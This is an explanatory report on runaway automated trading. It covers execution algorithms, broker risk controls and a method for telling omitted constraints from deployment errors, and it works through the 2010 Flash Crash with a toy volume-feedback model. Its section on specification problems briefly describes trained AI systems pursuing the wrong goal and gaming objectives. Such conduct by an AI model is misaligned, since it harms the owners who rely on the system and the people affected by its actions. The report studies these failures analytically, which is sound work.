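# Omitted constraints and deployment errors in runaway automated trading

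## How automated orders reach a market, and who investigates when they go wrong

Automated trading is the use of computer programs to place orders in financial markets. A person usually decides what to buy or sell and how much, and a program then chooses the timing, size and often the price of each order. By 2010, electronic trading had largely replaced floor trading. In *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking* (2010), Gensler, then chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, said that 88 percent of futures and options trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) was electronic.

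Automated trading programs have several times flooded a market with orders that their owners did not want. In these runaway incidents, a system keeps acting on a market in a way that its owner would have stopped at once on seeing it. The cause may be an omitted constraint, meaning that the program carries out its instruction but the instruction lacks a limit the owner would have endorsed beforehand. A possible example is the program that sold stock index futures in May 2010 with no price limit. The cause may also be a deployment error, where the code or settings in operation differ from what the firm approved, as happened at the broker Knight Capital in August 2012. Both look from outside like a stream of orders that nobody stops, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of which system controls what as an order passes from the trader to the exchange.

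### From the trader's decision to the order book

Suppose a pension fund decides to sell 500,000 shares of a company trading at about $40, a sale worth about $20 million. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) describes the route the order takes. The portfolio manager enters it in the fund's order management system, software that tracks positions and cash and checks orders against the law and the fund's own rules. That system may combine the order with sales of the same share by other managers at the firm, or match part of it against their purchases. The remainder goes to an execution management system, which shows market data to the fund's trader and connects to brokers.

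The trader picks an execution algorithm, a broker's program that decides when to sell and in what pieces. Gensler told the senators that this took "only a few clicks on a drop down menu". The investor could choose the period for the trade, the maximum share of market volume it could take up, and how much of the order other traders would see before clicking "OK".

The broker receives the whole trade as a parent order. The algorithm splits it into small child orders and sends them out over minutes or hours, because offering 500,000 shares at once would push the price down before most of them sold. Even small orders move prices slightly. In Beason and Wahal's data, orders priced to trade immediately moved quotes by about 0.02% within ten seconds, and orders that waited for a buyer or seller moved them by a little under 0.01%.

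Those data cover four algorithms at one large broker from 2012 to 2016. The average parent order was worth $287,000, ran for 84 minutes and made up 4.8 percent of trading in the stock during that time. It produced 126 child orders, of which 38 led to a trade. Algorithms cancel many unfilled orders and try again, so the child orders behind an average parent added up to $918,000, more than three times what the client wanted to trade. This is normal, and it is safe as long as the software subtracts each completed sale from the parent order and stops at zero. If that count fails, the excess child orders look just like the earlier ones.

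An order router then picks a destination for each child order, since the same US share trades on many exchanges and in dark pools, venues that do not display their orders. At some firms the router also splits the original order into child orders, as Knight's did. Part of the router's work is shaped by the Order Protection Rule, which generally keeps a venue from trading at a worse price than one displayed elsewhere. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, proposed rescinding the rule in June 2026, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026).

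The exchange matches each child order against the order book, the list of unfilled orders ranked by price. Suppose the book holds bids for 1,000 shares at $40.00, 2,000 at $39.99 and 5,000 at $39.95. A market order trades immediately at whatever prices are available, so a market order to sell 5,000 shares fills the two best bids and 2,000 shares of the third, for an average of just under $39.98. A limit order sets a worst acceptable price. With a limit of $39.99, the same order sells 3,000 shares, and the other 2,000 wait in the book for a buyer. Beason and Wahal found that market orders made up under 0.4 percent of the child orders sent by institutions' algorithms, while earlier studies put the figure for retail investors at over half. But a limit on each child order does not protect the parent order, because an algorithm can send a thousand limit orders, each priced a little below the last,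 and keep selling as the market falls.

How far a sale moves the price depends on liquidity, the ease of trading a given amount without much effect on price. Liquidity can't be observed directly, but Gensler listed three proxies that CFTC staff used: trading volume, the spread (the gap between the best bid and the best offer), and market depth (the quantity waiting in the book near the current price). Market makers, firms that quote prices on both sides and earn the spread, supply much of that depth. Many of them are high-frequency traders, whose programs place and cancel orders within tiny fractions of a second. If they withdraw their quotes, depth can vanish while volume stays high.

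A fund that fears a general fall in share prices can keep its shares and offset losses on them by selling index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a stock index. The best-known is the E-Mini S&P 500, which made up more than 80 percent of the value of outstanding US stock index futures in 2010, by Gensler's figures. According to CME Group's *E-mini Equity Index Frequently Asked Questions*, a move of a quarter of an index point is worth $12.50 per contract, so a full point is worth $50, and with the index at 1,000 one contract stands for $50,000 of shares. The contract settles in cash every quarter, and a trader puts down only about 5 percent of its value at the start, as CME Group's *Understanding E-mini S&P 500 Futures* explains. It trades only on CME's electronic system, Globex, so a program selling E-Minis doesn't have to choose a venue.

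### What an execution instruction leaves free

Brokers offer much the same menu of algorithms everywhere, and every item on it fixes some things about the trade and lets others vary.

A volume-participation algorithm trades a set percentage of recent market volume, called its participation rate. At 10 percent, it will have sold the fund's 500,000 shares once the whole market has traded 5 million. That takes five hours if the market trades a million shares an hour, but only thirty minutes if trading speeds up tenfold, because the instruction sets neither a duration nor a price. Traders accept this because, as Gensler explained, they generally treat higher volume as a reasonable proxy for better liquidity, though the proxy fails when volume rises because everyone is trying to sell.

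A second common target is the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, which is the total money that changed hands in a share over some period divided by the number of shares traded. If 1,000 shares trade at $40 and 3,000 at $38, the VWAP is $38.50. An algorithm aiming for it usually spreads the order over the day to match the normal pattern of trading volume. Because the target moves with the market, it doesn't limit the price at which the algorithm trades. If the share falls to $30, the benchmark falls too, and the algorithm can hit its target almost perfectly while the fund sells at a price it would never have agreed to.

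A time schedule (TWAP, for time-weighted average price) sells equal amounts in equal intervals, here perhaps 100,000 shares an hour for five hours. It keeps to that pace whatever the price or the fund's share of trading, so in a quiet hour when only 200,000 shares change hands, the fund's sales would make up half the volume. Implementation-shortfall algorithms are designed to keep the final average price close to the price at the moment of the decision to sell. The program largely sets the pace, balancing the cost of selling fast against the risk that the price drifts away in the meantime.

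The client can add a price limit to any of these, beyond which the algorithm must not trade. The order may then go unfinished, leaving the fund at the end of the day with shares it badly wanted to sell, which helps to explain why traders often omit the limit. In the broker ITG's figures for large US companies, published in Markets Media's *Algorithmic Trading Usage* (2016), 91 percent of orders to dark-pool algorithms carried limits, against 8 percent of orders to the scheduled kinds (TWAP, VWAP and volume participation). Beason and Wahal report "significant usage" of price and volume limits at their broker, so practice evidently varied. But in ITG's figures, most scheduled orders had no price limit six years after the crash of May 2010, which is a reason to hesitate before calling a missing limit a mistake.

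### Where a control can sit

The earliest place to stop a bad order is the screen where a person types it. Controls there include hard blocks, which the trader cannot override, and soft blocks, which the trader can click past. The next place is the algorithm, where the client's price limit, volume cap and end time apply.

A check at the router can compare the orders going out with the parent order that came in. This is the broker's last chance to catch a fault in its own order-splitting software, because every earlier check covers only the parent order. A firm-wide capital limit adds up positions and outstanding orders across all accounts and stops trading when the total passes a threshold, whatever the reason. To stop trading, it needs a direct link to order entry. A display that a risk manager has to watch is slower and depends on the manager knowing the limits.

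Exchanges have their own controls. In 2010, Gensler described several that CME used. The exchange rejected orders priced outside a band around the market price and orders above a maximum size. It also had a "stop logic" function for stop-loss orders, which become active only when the price reaches a chosen level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger another. When the system detected that a chain of these sales was about to start, it paused trading, for five seconds in the case of the E-Mini.

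Execution algorithms get past some of these checks in normal operation. A maximum order size stops one order for 75,000 contracts but not the same quantity in small pieces, and a price band that moves with the market allows a long fall made of small steps. The usual solution is to combine several controls. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade body, FIA, lists maximum order size and price tolerance along with a maximum position for the day and "cancel-on-disconnect", which withdraws a firm's waiting orders when its connection drops. In a presentation to a CFTC committee, FIA also argued that every electronic order should pass through controls at the exchange, and that exchanges should offer tools for orders that a trading system may no longer control.

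### What the Market Access Rule requires

US law requires some of these controls for trading in shares and other securities. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, with *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Its first parts took effect in July 2011.

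*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires brokers to have financial and regulatory controls. The financial controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also be designed to reject erroneous orders, meaning those outside appropriate price or size parameters, whether one at a time or over a short period, and those that look like duplicates. The regulatory controls must be reasonably designed to limit access to people and accounts the broker has approved, prevent trades in securities that a customer may not trade, and get reports of completed trades to the broker's surveillance staff immediately.

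The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may hand some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but none of the financial ones. It must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the system complies.

The rule contains no figures, so the broker decides what counts as an appropriate size or threshold. It does not require a client to set a price limit on a parent order, or a broker to insist on one. It covers only securities, so it does not apply to orders for the E-Mini, which is a future. It also does not specify where in a firm's chain of systems the checks must sit. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the SEC's view that the check for erroneous orders belongs immediately before they leave for the market, and that controls further upstream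 do not make up for a gap there. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to study the SEC's order closely, since the agency had issued no formal guidance on the rule. The rule was still in force in July 2025, when the SEC asked for comments on extending the rule's record-keeping requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025).

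### Who writes the post-mortem

Outsiders learn about a runaway incident mostly from a post-mortem, a published account of its causes. The content of that account depends heavily on who wrote it and for what purpose.

After a disturbance across a whole market, the regulators' staff may reconstruct what happened. The CFTC lists the documents that followed the crash of 6 May 2010 in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*: preliminary findings from CFTC and SEC staff twelve days later, final findings at the end of September, and an advisory committee's recommendations the following February. Staff in such an inquiry can see information that outsiders cannot, and the CFTC's staff worked out, account by account, who had bought and sold most in the worst half hour. But they study the market and do not decide whether anyone broke a rule. Gensler, testifying two days after the preliminary findings,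 described one large seller without naming it, and introduced the facts about its algorithm with "we understand". An account of this kind can describe a program's effect on prices in detail but contain little about what its owner meant it to do, which one needs to know before calling a limit "omitted".

In an enforcement order, a regulator sets out facts about one firm and concludes that it broke a rule. The firm usually settles. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and consented to the SEC's order "without admitting or denying the findings", apart from the SEC's jurisdiction, so no court tested the findings. The order finds that Knight "willfully" violated the rule, but a footnote explains that in securities law this means only that a person knows what he is doing, even if he doesn't know that it breaks a rule. Orders like this one are often the best source on a firm's internal systems, down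 to single servers and unread e-mails. But the Market Access Rule is about controls, so any order that finds a breach of it will describe missing or weak controls, whatever set off the trouble.

The Knight case was the SEC's first under the rule, though WilmerHale notes that exchanges had already disciplined members under it, NASDAQ as early as December 2011. Firms and exchanges sometimes publish their own accounts, and academics study trading records, though they can seldom get them. Beason and Wahal obtained theirs from an anonymous broker and note that brokers withhold such data for fear of revealing how their algorithms are designed. A firm that catches a runaway program early and absorbs the loss has little reason to tell anyone, which complicates any attempt to count these failures.

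## How to tell an omitted constraint from a deployment error

The two kinds of failure differ in what the owner approved, so classifying an incident requires comparing what ran with what the owner meant to run.

### The three questions

The first question is whether the incident was an omitted constraint. It was if the harm would still have happened with the system running exactly as approved, on the inputs its owners meant to give it, and if a limit the owners would have endorsed beforehand would have prevented that harm. "Approved" refers to the design, meaning what the people responsible understood the program would do, so a bug that nobody noticed before sign-off does not count as approved behaviour. If the owners would have refused every limit that could have prevented the harm, the loss is a risk they took, not an omitted constraint.

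If the harm would not have happened, the second question is what differed. In a deployment error, the installed code or settings are not the approved ones, because a rollout missed a machine or because somebody changed a configuration file, reactivated an old function or went back to an earlier version. In an input error, a person or a data feed supplies a wrong value to a system that is otherwise in order. In an implementation defect, the approved code does not do what its design specifies. Trained models can also show learned misbehaviour, in which the model acts harmfully even though the instruction, input and installation were all as intended. DeepMind (2022) described one way this can happen, "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system trained with a correct specification competently pursues the wrong goal.

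The third question is which backstop should have stopped the activity, and why it didn't. A backstop is an independent control that works regardless of the trigger, which is the fault that started the activity. Investigators need to distinguish the two. A firm-wide capital limit, for example, would halt runaway trading caused by either an omitted constraint or a deployment error, so its absence isn't evidence for either.

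### One bad sale, several explanations

In the earlier hypothetical example, a pension fund sells 500,000 shares priced at about $40, using a volume-participation algorithm set to 10 percent with no price limit. When the market trades its usual million shares an hour, the sale takes five hours and the price hardly moves. This time, the fund receives an average of $36 a share, $2 million less in total than it would have at $40. Several faults could cause this shortfall.

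Perhaps the system ran as approved and the harm happened anyway. Another large seller flooded the market, volume rose to ten million shares an hour, and the algorithm, still trading 10 percent of volume, sold everything in half an hour while the price fell to $30. An hour later the price was back at $39.50. Now suppose the fund's trading manual tells traders to call the portfolio manager before selling more than 5 percent below the price at the time of the decision. The fund had then in effect endorsed a limit of $38, and leaving it out of the algorithm was an omitted constraint. With that limit, the algorithm would have sold 200,000 shares at an average of, say, $39 and stopped, and the trader could have sold the other 300,000 later at $39.50. The shortfall would have been $350,000.

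Or perhaps the market was quiet, but the algorithm accounted for 50 percent of trading volume instead of 10 percent, finished in an hour, and pushed the price down by itself. Trading at 10 percent would have done no harm, so an investigator has to find out where the 50 percent came from. If the broker's last update copied a settings file from the test laboratory onto the live server, and that file set the rate to 50, it was a deployment error. If the trader meant 10 and typed 50, it was an input error. A less obvious possibility is that the code might add up volume figures from five venues when each figure already covers the whole market, so that it counts five million shares for every million traded and takes 10 percent of that. This is an implementation defect, assuming the design called for 10 percent of actual volume. If the code was right but a data feed reported five million by mistake,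 it was also an input error. Trading records from the exchange cannot distinguish these causes, so the investigator needs the settings file, the trader's entries and the design document.

Suppose the broker's backstop is an alarm that halts any algorithm responsible for more than a quarter of the volume over five minutes. In the quiet market, it should have halted the sale after about 42,000 shares. If somebody had switched it off for maintenance, the incident record should list that along with the wrong settings file. In the fast market, the alarm would not have triggered even if it was working, because the fund never exceeded 10 percent of the volume. Only a control tied to the price could have helped there.

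A limit of $38 would have reduced the loss in the quiet market too. The wrong settings file is still a deployment error rather than an omitted constraint, because with the right file the fund would not have needed the limit. The missing limit belongs under the third question, but the algorithm itself enforces the price limit, so a fault in the algorithm may also disable it.

Both faults can also occur at once. Suppose the wrong file went live on the day of the flood of selling, and the fund lost $3 million when it would have lost $2 million at the right rate. Answering only yes to the first question would hide the deployment error. It is better to record two triggers and attribute $2 million of the loss to the missing limit and $1 million to the wrong file.

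### Specification problems and change management

AI safety researchers treat omitted constraints as problems of specification, the task of conveying to a system what its designers want. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) sort machine learning accidents by where in the process things went wrong, beginning with designers who write down the wrong objective. They imagine a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the objective covers only the box. The designer should have asked for something closer to the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". An order to sell at 10 percent of volume similarly leaves out any constraint on price.

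A designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues point out that there may be too many kinds of "vase" to list. They discuss instead giving the system a limited "budget" for its impact on its surroundings, which requires someone to define impact. A participation rate is a crude budget of this kind that fails in a market panic.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer builds in) and the revealed specification (what the system is seen to do). An omitted constraint is a gap between the ideal and design specifications. Specification problems also include specification gaming, where a system satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). The fund's algorithm did achieve the intended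 outcome, selling the shares, and the harm was a side effect.

Deployment errors do not fit obviously into any of the three categories into which DeepMind researchers divided AI safety in 2018: specification, robustness and assurance. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that published Rudner and Toner's paper, uses the same categories. Robustness means that a system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance means that its operators can easily analyse and understand it. CSET's overview expressly leaves out how to integrate systems into existing networks and how to train the people who operate them.

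Engineers who run large online services have given deployment much more attention. They practice change management, which means reviewing, testing and recording each change to live software, releasing it in stages, and keeping a way to undo it. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, based on thousands of internal reports from 2010 to 2017, found that new program versions triggered 37 percent of outages and configuration changes triggered another 31 percent. But it lists deployment planning as the root cause of under 7 percent, and software as the root cause of 41 percent. Presumably many of those releases correctly delivered approved code that was itself faulty. An incident that begins with an update may therefore still be an implementation defect, and distinguishing that from a deployment error requires a record of the approved version and of what each machine was running.

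Google also uses "trigger" more loosely, to include ordinary events such as a change in users' behaviour (9 percent of triggers). In that sense, the surge in volume would be the trigger of the fund's bad sale in the fast market, but in this report the trigger is the missing limit.

The result may depend heavily on how failures are counted. *Out of control* (2003), published by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, traced each failure to the stage of the control system's life at which it arose. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, 44 percent of the 34 incidents were caused primarily by inadequate specification, 20 percent by changes after commissioning, and 6 percent by installation and commissioning. The analysis dates from 1995, so the contrast with Google may be due as much to the kind of system as to the counting method.

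Public reports often don't contain enough information to answer the second question. Bunschoten (2025), in *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports*, collected 979 incident reports from Google's status pages and found a stated root cause in only 258. Of those, 56 were too vague to classify. A computer model did most of the sorting, but even a better classifier couldn't identify causes missing from the reports.

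### The objection that there is no single cause

Several theorists of accidents think that the search for *the* cause of a failure is a mistake. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Hazardous systems have many layers of defence, including equipment, training and procedures, and these stop most single faults.
2. A catastrophe therefore needs several faults at once, each of them necessary and none sufficient alone.
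3. If each was necessary, nothing in the events themselves marks one of them out as the cause.
4. Whoever names a "root cause" is therefore following some other rule, and the choice can do damage, because people repair what the report names and neglect the rest.

The physician Richard Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, concludes that naming a root cause is "fundamentally wrong" and reflects a need to blame a specific person or thing. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, writes that investigators in practice trace events backwards until they reach one that is familiar, departs from a standard, or looks fixable. Sometimes they stop because the information runs out or because the answer is politically acceptable. Leveson cites the 1994 crash of a China Airlines A300 at Nagoya, which killed 264 people, as an example of the damage this can do. Earlier incidents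 with the same type of aircraft had led to a modification of its flight control computers. But investigators had not labelled the computer problem a "cause", so the modification was only recommended, and the airline put it off.

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) is even more pessimistic. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) summarises his view that accidents are bound to happen where a system's parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly coupled that people have no time to step in. Extra safety devices may even raise the risk by adding complexity. From 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm, Min and Borch argue that automated markets fit this description, since competing algorithms all respond to the same data. This makes the first of the three questions hard to answer, because saying what would have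 happened if one firm's program had run as approved requires guessing how everyone else's programs would have responded.

The second premise seems right for most large incidents. In *The origins of an incident*, McCallum (2023) applies it to Knight Capital, where a new order type at the New York Stock Exchange, the reuse of some old code and an incomplete rollout combined. McCallum expects that the firm would still be in business if any one of these had been absent. But equally necessary conditions can differ in kind. The exchange meant to launch its order type and Knight's developers meant to reuse the code, while nobody meant to leave the rollout incomplete. The test identifies that departure from intent without implying that it was the most important cause.

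The solution is to record the trigger and the backstop separately, without naming a culprit. *Incidents*, an engineer's review of critical failures, takes a similar approach. It classifies failures by trigger because most have several root causes, and it adds that a trigger may only have exposed an existing problem.

Leveson anticipates this reply, and holds that the usual division into proximate and contributory causes has no better basis than the choice of a root cause. This objection has less force against the distinction between trigger and backstop, because a fault that starts the orders differs from a control meant to stop them, whichever matters more. It does apply to the choice of trigger. An investigator tracing the fund's bad sale backward could stop at the settings file, at the engineer who copied it, or at the manager who cut the testing budget. Under the test, the investigator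 stops at the departure from what the owner approved or, if there is none, at the missing limit. That rule is a convention, and one of those on Leveson's list. Two investigators who follow it should usually stop at the same place, but it biases the results, because a firm that writes down its approvals in detail will appear to have more deployment errors than a firm that gives them by telephone.

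A 2021 failure at Google is a good test of the method because it looks at first like an omitted constraint. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (USENIX, 2024), by Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss, describes a program that reduces the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. For one critical service, the program received a usage figure that was far too low and, as designed, calculated a much smaller quota. The reduction was delayed for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody was notified, and it caused a significant outage when it took effect.

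By the three questions, this was an input error, and the backstop could not work because nobody knew there was anything to stop. The engineers would surely have endorsed a rule against cutting a quota below a service's current needs, but the program would have checked that rule against the same wrong figure and cut the quota anyway. Where "the system" ends is debatable. The figure came from other Google software, and if the system includes that software, the input error may be an implementation defect. For trading, the practical boundary is the program that generates the orders, and data from other systems counts as input. Neither label captures the lesson Falzone and Treynor Sloss draw, that engineers had studied the program's decisions much more closely than the data behind them.

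### The objection from hindsight

After any harm, somebody can think of a limit that would have prevented it, so being able to name one does not show that a constraint was omitted. Otherwise, every loss in an approved system would count as an omitted constraint. Cook calls hindsight bias the main obstacle to accident investigation, because people who know the outcome overestimate how visible the warning signs were. Leveson quotes the inquiry into the Clapham Junction rail crash, which found "almost no human action or decision that cannot be made to look flawed" afterwards.

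The words "would have endorsed beforehand" are meant to exclude any limit that someone could formulate only by knowing what happened, such as a ban on selling between 2.30 and 3.00 that afternoon. The limit must also be precise enough for the program to apply. Otherwise "don't do anything foolish" would count, since every owner would have endorsed it.

The owner must also have been willing to pay for the limit on days when nothing went wrong. In the invented sale, a limit of $38 would have saved $1.65 million. If a day like that comes once in ten years, the limit is worth $165,000 a year. If the limit would also interrupt ten harmless sales a year, at a cost of $50,000 each in delay, it would cost the fund $500,000 a year. The fund would then be right to refuse it, and the loss that afternoon would have resulted from a sensible policy. The best evidence of the owner's willingness to pay dates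 from before the event, such as written rules, limits on the same desk's other orders, and warnings from colleagues, and what an owner says after losing money is much weaker evidence.

This does not always produce an answer. Many owners never considered the matter, and the fund's manager might have agreed to "protection against a crash" but turned down "a risk that the order won't finish", although both describe the same limit. The level of the limit also matters. If the fund would have accepted a limit at $32 but not at $38, and the price fell steadily from $38 to $30, the algorithm would have sold 425,000 shares before stopping. The shortfall would have been about $1.4 million instead of $2 million, and it isn't clear whether a limit that saves less than a third of the loss "would have prevented" the harm.

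A harder problem is that the test depends only on what the owner wants. Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a stand-in for something more important, avoiding harm to other people. An owner who sells in a panic may push down the price for everyone else, and may have refused a price limit because others would bear most of the cost. Under the test, there would then be no omitted constraint, however much damage the sale did.

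## The 2010 sell algorithm, which had no price or time limit

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down 1,010 points on the day, or about 9 percent. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official account by CFTC and SEC staff, traces the start of this "Flash Crash" to one automated sale of stock index futures. It describes no malfunction in the program that carried out the sale. The program sold as its user had set it to, which makes this the best-known possible example of an omitted constraint in trading.

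### Nineteen minutes of selling

Bad economic news from Europe had made markets "skittish all day", as CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton put it in *Crash Cart* (2010). By 2:30 p.m. New York time, orders waiting to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion, according to CFTC and SEC staff.

At 2:32, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The staff did not name the group, but according to Rooney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, news reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager. The company had said in May that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and did not intend to disrupt the market.

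The group used a volume-participation algorithm, set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's volume "without regard to price or time". Trading figures in *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), which CME Group, the exchange's owner, published four days later, show that about 14,800 contracts changed hands each minute between 2:30 and 2:35. At that volume, the algorithm would sell about 1,330 contracts a minute, so a user might have expected the sale of 75,000 contracts to take about 56 minutes. The actual sale took about 19 minutes.

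The first buyers included high-frequency traders, who rarely hold a position for long. The CFTC and SEC staff found that these traders built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts before they began to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they cut that holding by about 2,000 contracts but traded nearly 140,000, largely because short-term traders kept passing the same contracts to one another. The algorithm's target depended on total volume, so this resale made it sell faster. The E-Mini lost about 3 percent in those four minutes.

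In the worst stretch, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, 49 percent of all trading, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Orders waiting to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent.

At 2:45:28, with the E-Mini at 1,056, the exchange's stop logic paused trading for five seconds because waiting stop-loss orders would have led to trades outside the 6-point range that CME Group allowed. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 as the price recovered and finished at about 2:51.

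CME's volume figures fit this account fairly well overall, but less well in detail. If trading was even within each five-minute interval, about 454,000 contracts traded between 2:32 and 2:45, and about 317,000 between 2:45 and 2:51. That would make the program's share roughly 8 percent in the first period and 13 percent in the second. The low first figure is expected because, when volume is rising, 9 percent of the previous minute's volume is less than 9 percent of the current minute's. The 13 percent is harder to explain, though the staff's round numbers and approximate times may account for some of the difference.

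### From futures to single shares

Some of the firms buying E-Minis were arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences between markets. They bought the futures and at the same moment sold an equal value of shares, or of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. This carried the selling into the stock market, and SPY fell about 3 percent along with the E-Mini.

CFTC and SEC staff said a second liquidity crisis followed, separate from the one in futures. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that people could check the data and decide whether to continue. Some market makers widened their spreads and others withdrew. In some shares, the only quotes left for market orders to trade against were then "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers post far from the market and never expect anyone to accept. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities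 took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

*The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets*, a working paper for the British government, also describes a feedback loop in this part of the crash. Erratic prices in individual shares led market makers to stop quoting funds like SPY, and the funds' bad prices then gave false signals about the shares.

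According to CME Group's timings, shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after E-Mini prices had started rising. The New York Stock Exchange had already put Accenture into a slower trading mode at 2:46:10, and orders went to other venues that had fewer bids. CME argued that its futures market had been a moderating influence and that the stock exchanges' differing rules were probably the problem. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the order of events makes it hard to blame the sell program directly for the one-cent trades.

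### The volume loop

Zigrand, Shin and Beunza (2011), in *Feedback Effects and Changes in the Diversity of Trading Strategies*, complained that neither the staff's findings nor the advisory committee's recommendations seemed to mention feedback loops explicitly. The complaint seems half fair, because the staff described each link in the loop, including the resale among fast traders and the algorithm's response to rising volume, but didn't work out when the loop would sustain itself.

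A toy model can show this. Time runs in minutes. Let q(t) be the number of contracts the program sells in minute t, V(t) the total volume, B the trading that has nothing to do with the program, and m the number of times that buyers resell each of the program's contracts within the minute. Then:

q(t+1) = 0.09 V(t)

V(t) = B + (1 + m) q(t)

Suppose the program sells 1,000 contracts and m is 5. Those contracts add 6,000 to the volume, so the program sells 540 more in the next minute because of them. The 540 lead to another 292, and the effect dies away. If m is 10, the first 1,000 contracts add 11,000 to the volume and lead to 990 more, so it hardly dies away at all. The feedback factor is 0.09(1 + m). While it stays below 1, sales settle at:

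0.09B / (1 − 0.09(1 + m))

When there are more than about 10.1 resales per contract, the factor exceeds 1 and sales grow every minute until the order is complete. The table uses a value of 15,000 contracts a minute for B, which is close to the real volume just after 2:30.

| Resales per contract (m) | Feedback factor | Steady sales per minute | Sales in the tenth minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
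| 0 | 0.09 | 0.099B | 1,480 | 51 minutes |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.196B | 2,930 | 27 minutes |
| 10 | 0.99 | 9B | 12,900 | 10 minutes |

The steady level of 9B matters little for an order of this size. With a feedback factor of 0.99, sales would take more than an hour to get halfway to that level, and the program runs out of contracts after ten minutes.

Volume averaged about 40,600 contracts a minute over the 19 minutes of the sale. If other trading had stayed at 15,000 contracts a minute and the rest had been only the program's contracts and their resales, m would have been about 5.5. That is probably too high, since other investors were also selling heavily. The CFTC and SEC staff put net sales by all long-term sellers between 2:32 and 2:45 at more than 80,000 contracts, of which the program accounted for 35,000. Averaged over the whole sale, the loop seems to have stayed well short of the point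 where it would feed itself indefinitely. At an m of 5.5, it would have cut the length of the sale by about half. But m may have been much higher for some seconds around 2:45.

The number of resales depends on who is buying. *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* notes that high-frequency firms have little capital, so they must resell quickly. A market maker with more money could hold the contracts until a long-term buyer arrived, so each sale would add less to the volume.

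### What a limit would have changed

To add prices to the model, suppose m is 10 and the index starts at 1,120 and falls one point for every 1,000 contracts the program sells. After five minutes, the program has sold 20,000 contracts and the index is at 1,100. Without a limit, it sells another 52,000 in the next five minutes and takes the index to about 1,048.

With a price limit of 1,100, the program stops after selling the first 20,000 contracts. Volume drops from about 88,000 contracts a minute to 15,000, because the resales stop too. The limit also resets the loop between selling and volume. If the index later rises above 1,100, the program starts again at 1,350 contracts a minute, because the volume its own selling had created is gone. But 55,000 contracts remain unsold, so the fund lacks nearly three-quarters of its hedge for as long as the index stays below 1,100.

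A cap of 1,500 contracts a minute on the program's selling would make the order take at least 50 minutes, however often other traders resold the contracts. On a quiet day with no resale, the cap would not slow the program. It would also let the fund complete the hedge, though it would give no protection if the price fell for other reasons.

The staff's percentages imply that the E-Mini was at about 1,107 at 2:41. A price limit of 1,100 would probably have stopped the program within a minute or two, after it had sold somewhat more than 20,000 contracts. It would then have sold up to 15,000 fewer contracts before the low. Researchers disagree about whether the crash would have happened anyway.

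Simulations suggest that selling pace matters. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) put a distressed seller into an artificial market and varied the maximum size of its orders, as a share of the last minute's volume, and the average time between them. Whether a crash occurred was "critically sensitive to both parameters".

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses a sale modelled on the one in 2010 as a shock to test the robustness of AI trading agents. In its simulated market, selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 percent, while selling 220,000 over five minutes lowers it by 9.2 percent. The second sale is less than twice as large but more than three and a half times as fast, and the price falls about three and a half times as far. This is partly because the simulation makes each share sold move the price up to five times as much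 when prices have recently been volatile. Both sales have a fixed length, so neither can speed up in response to trading volume as the 2010 program did.

### The assumption behind the instruction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the crash in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of AI far more capable than people. Bostrom points out that competent professionals may give a program an instruction that rests on a "normally sound assumption", in this case that volume is a good measure of liquidity. The program keeps following the instruction when the assumption fails.

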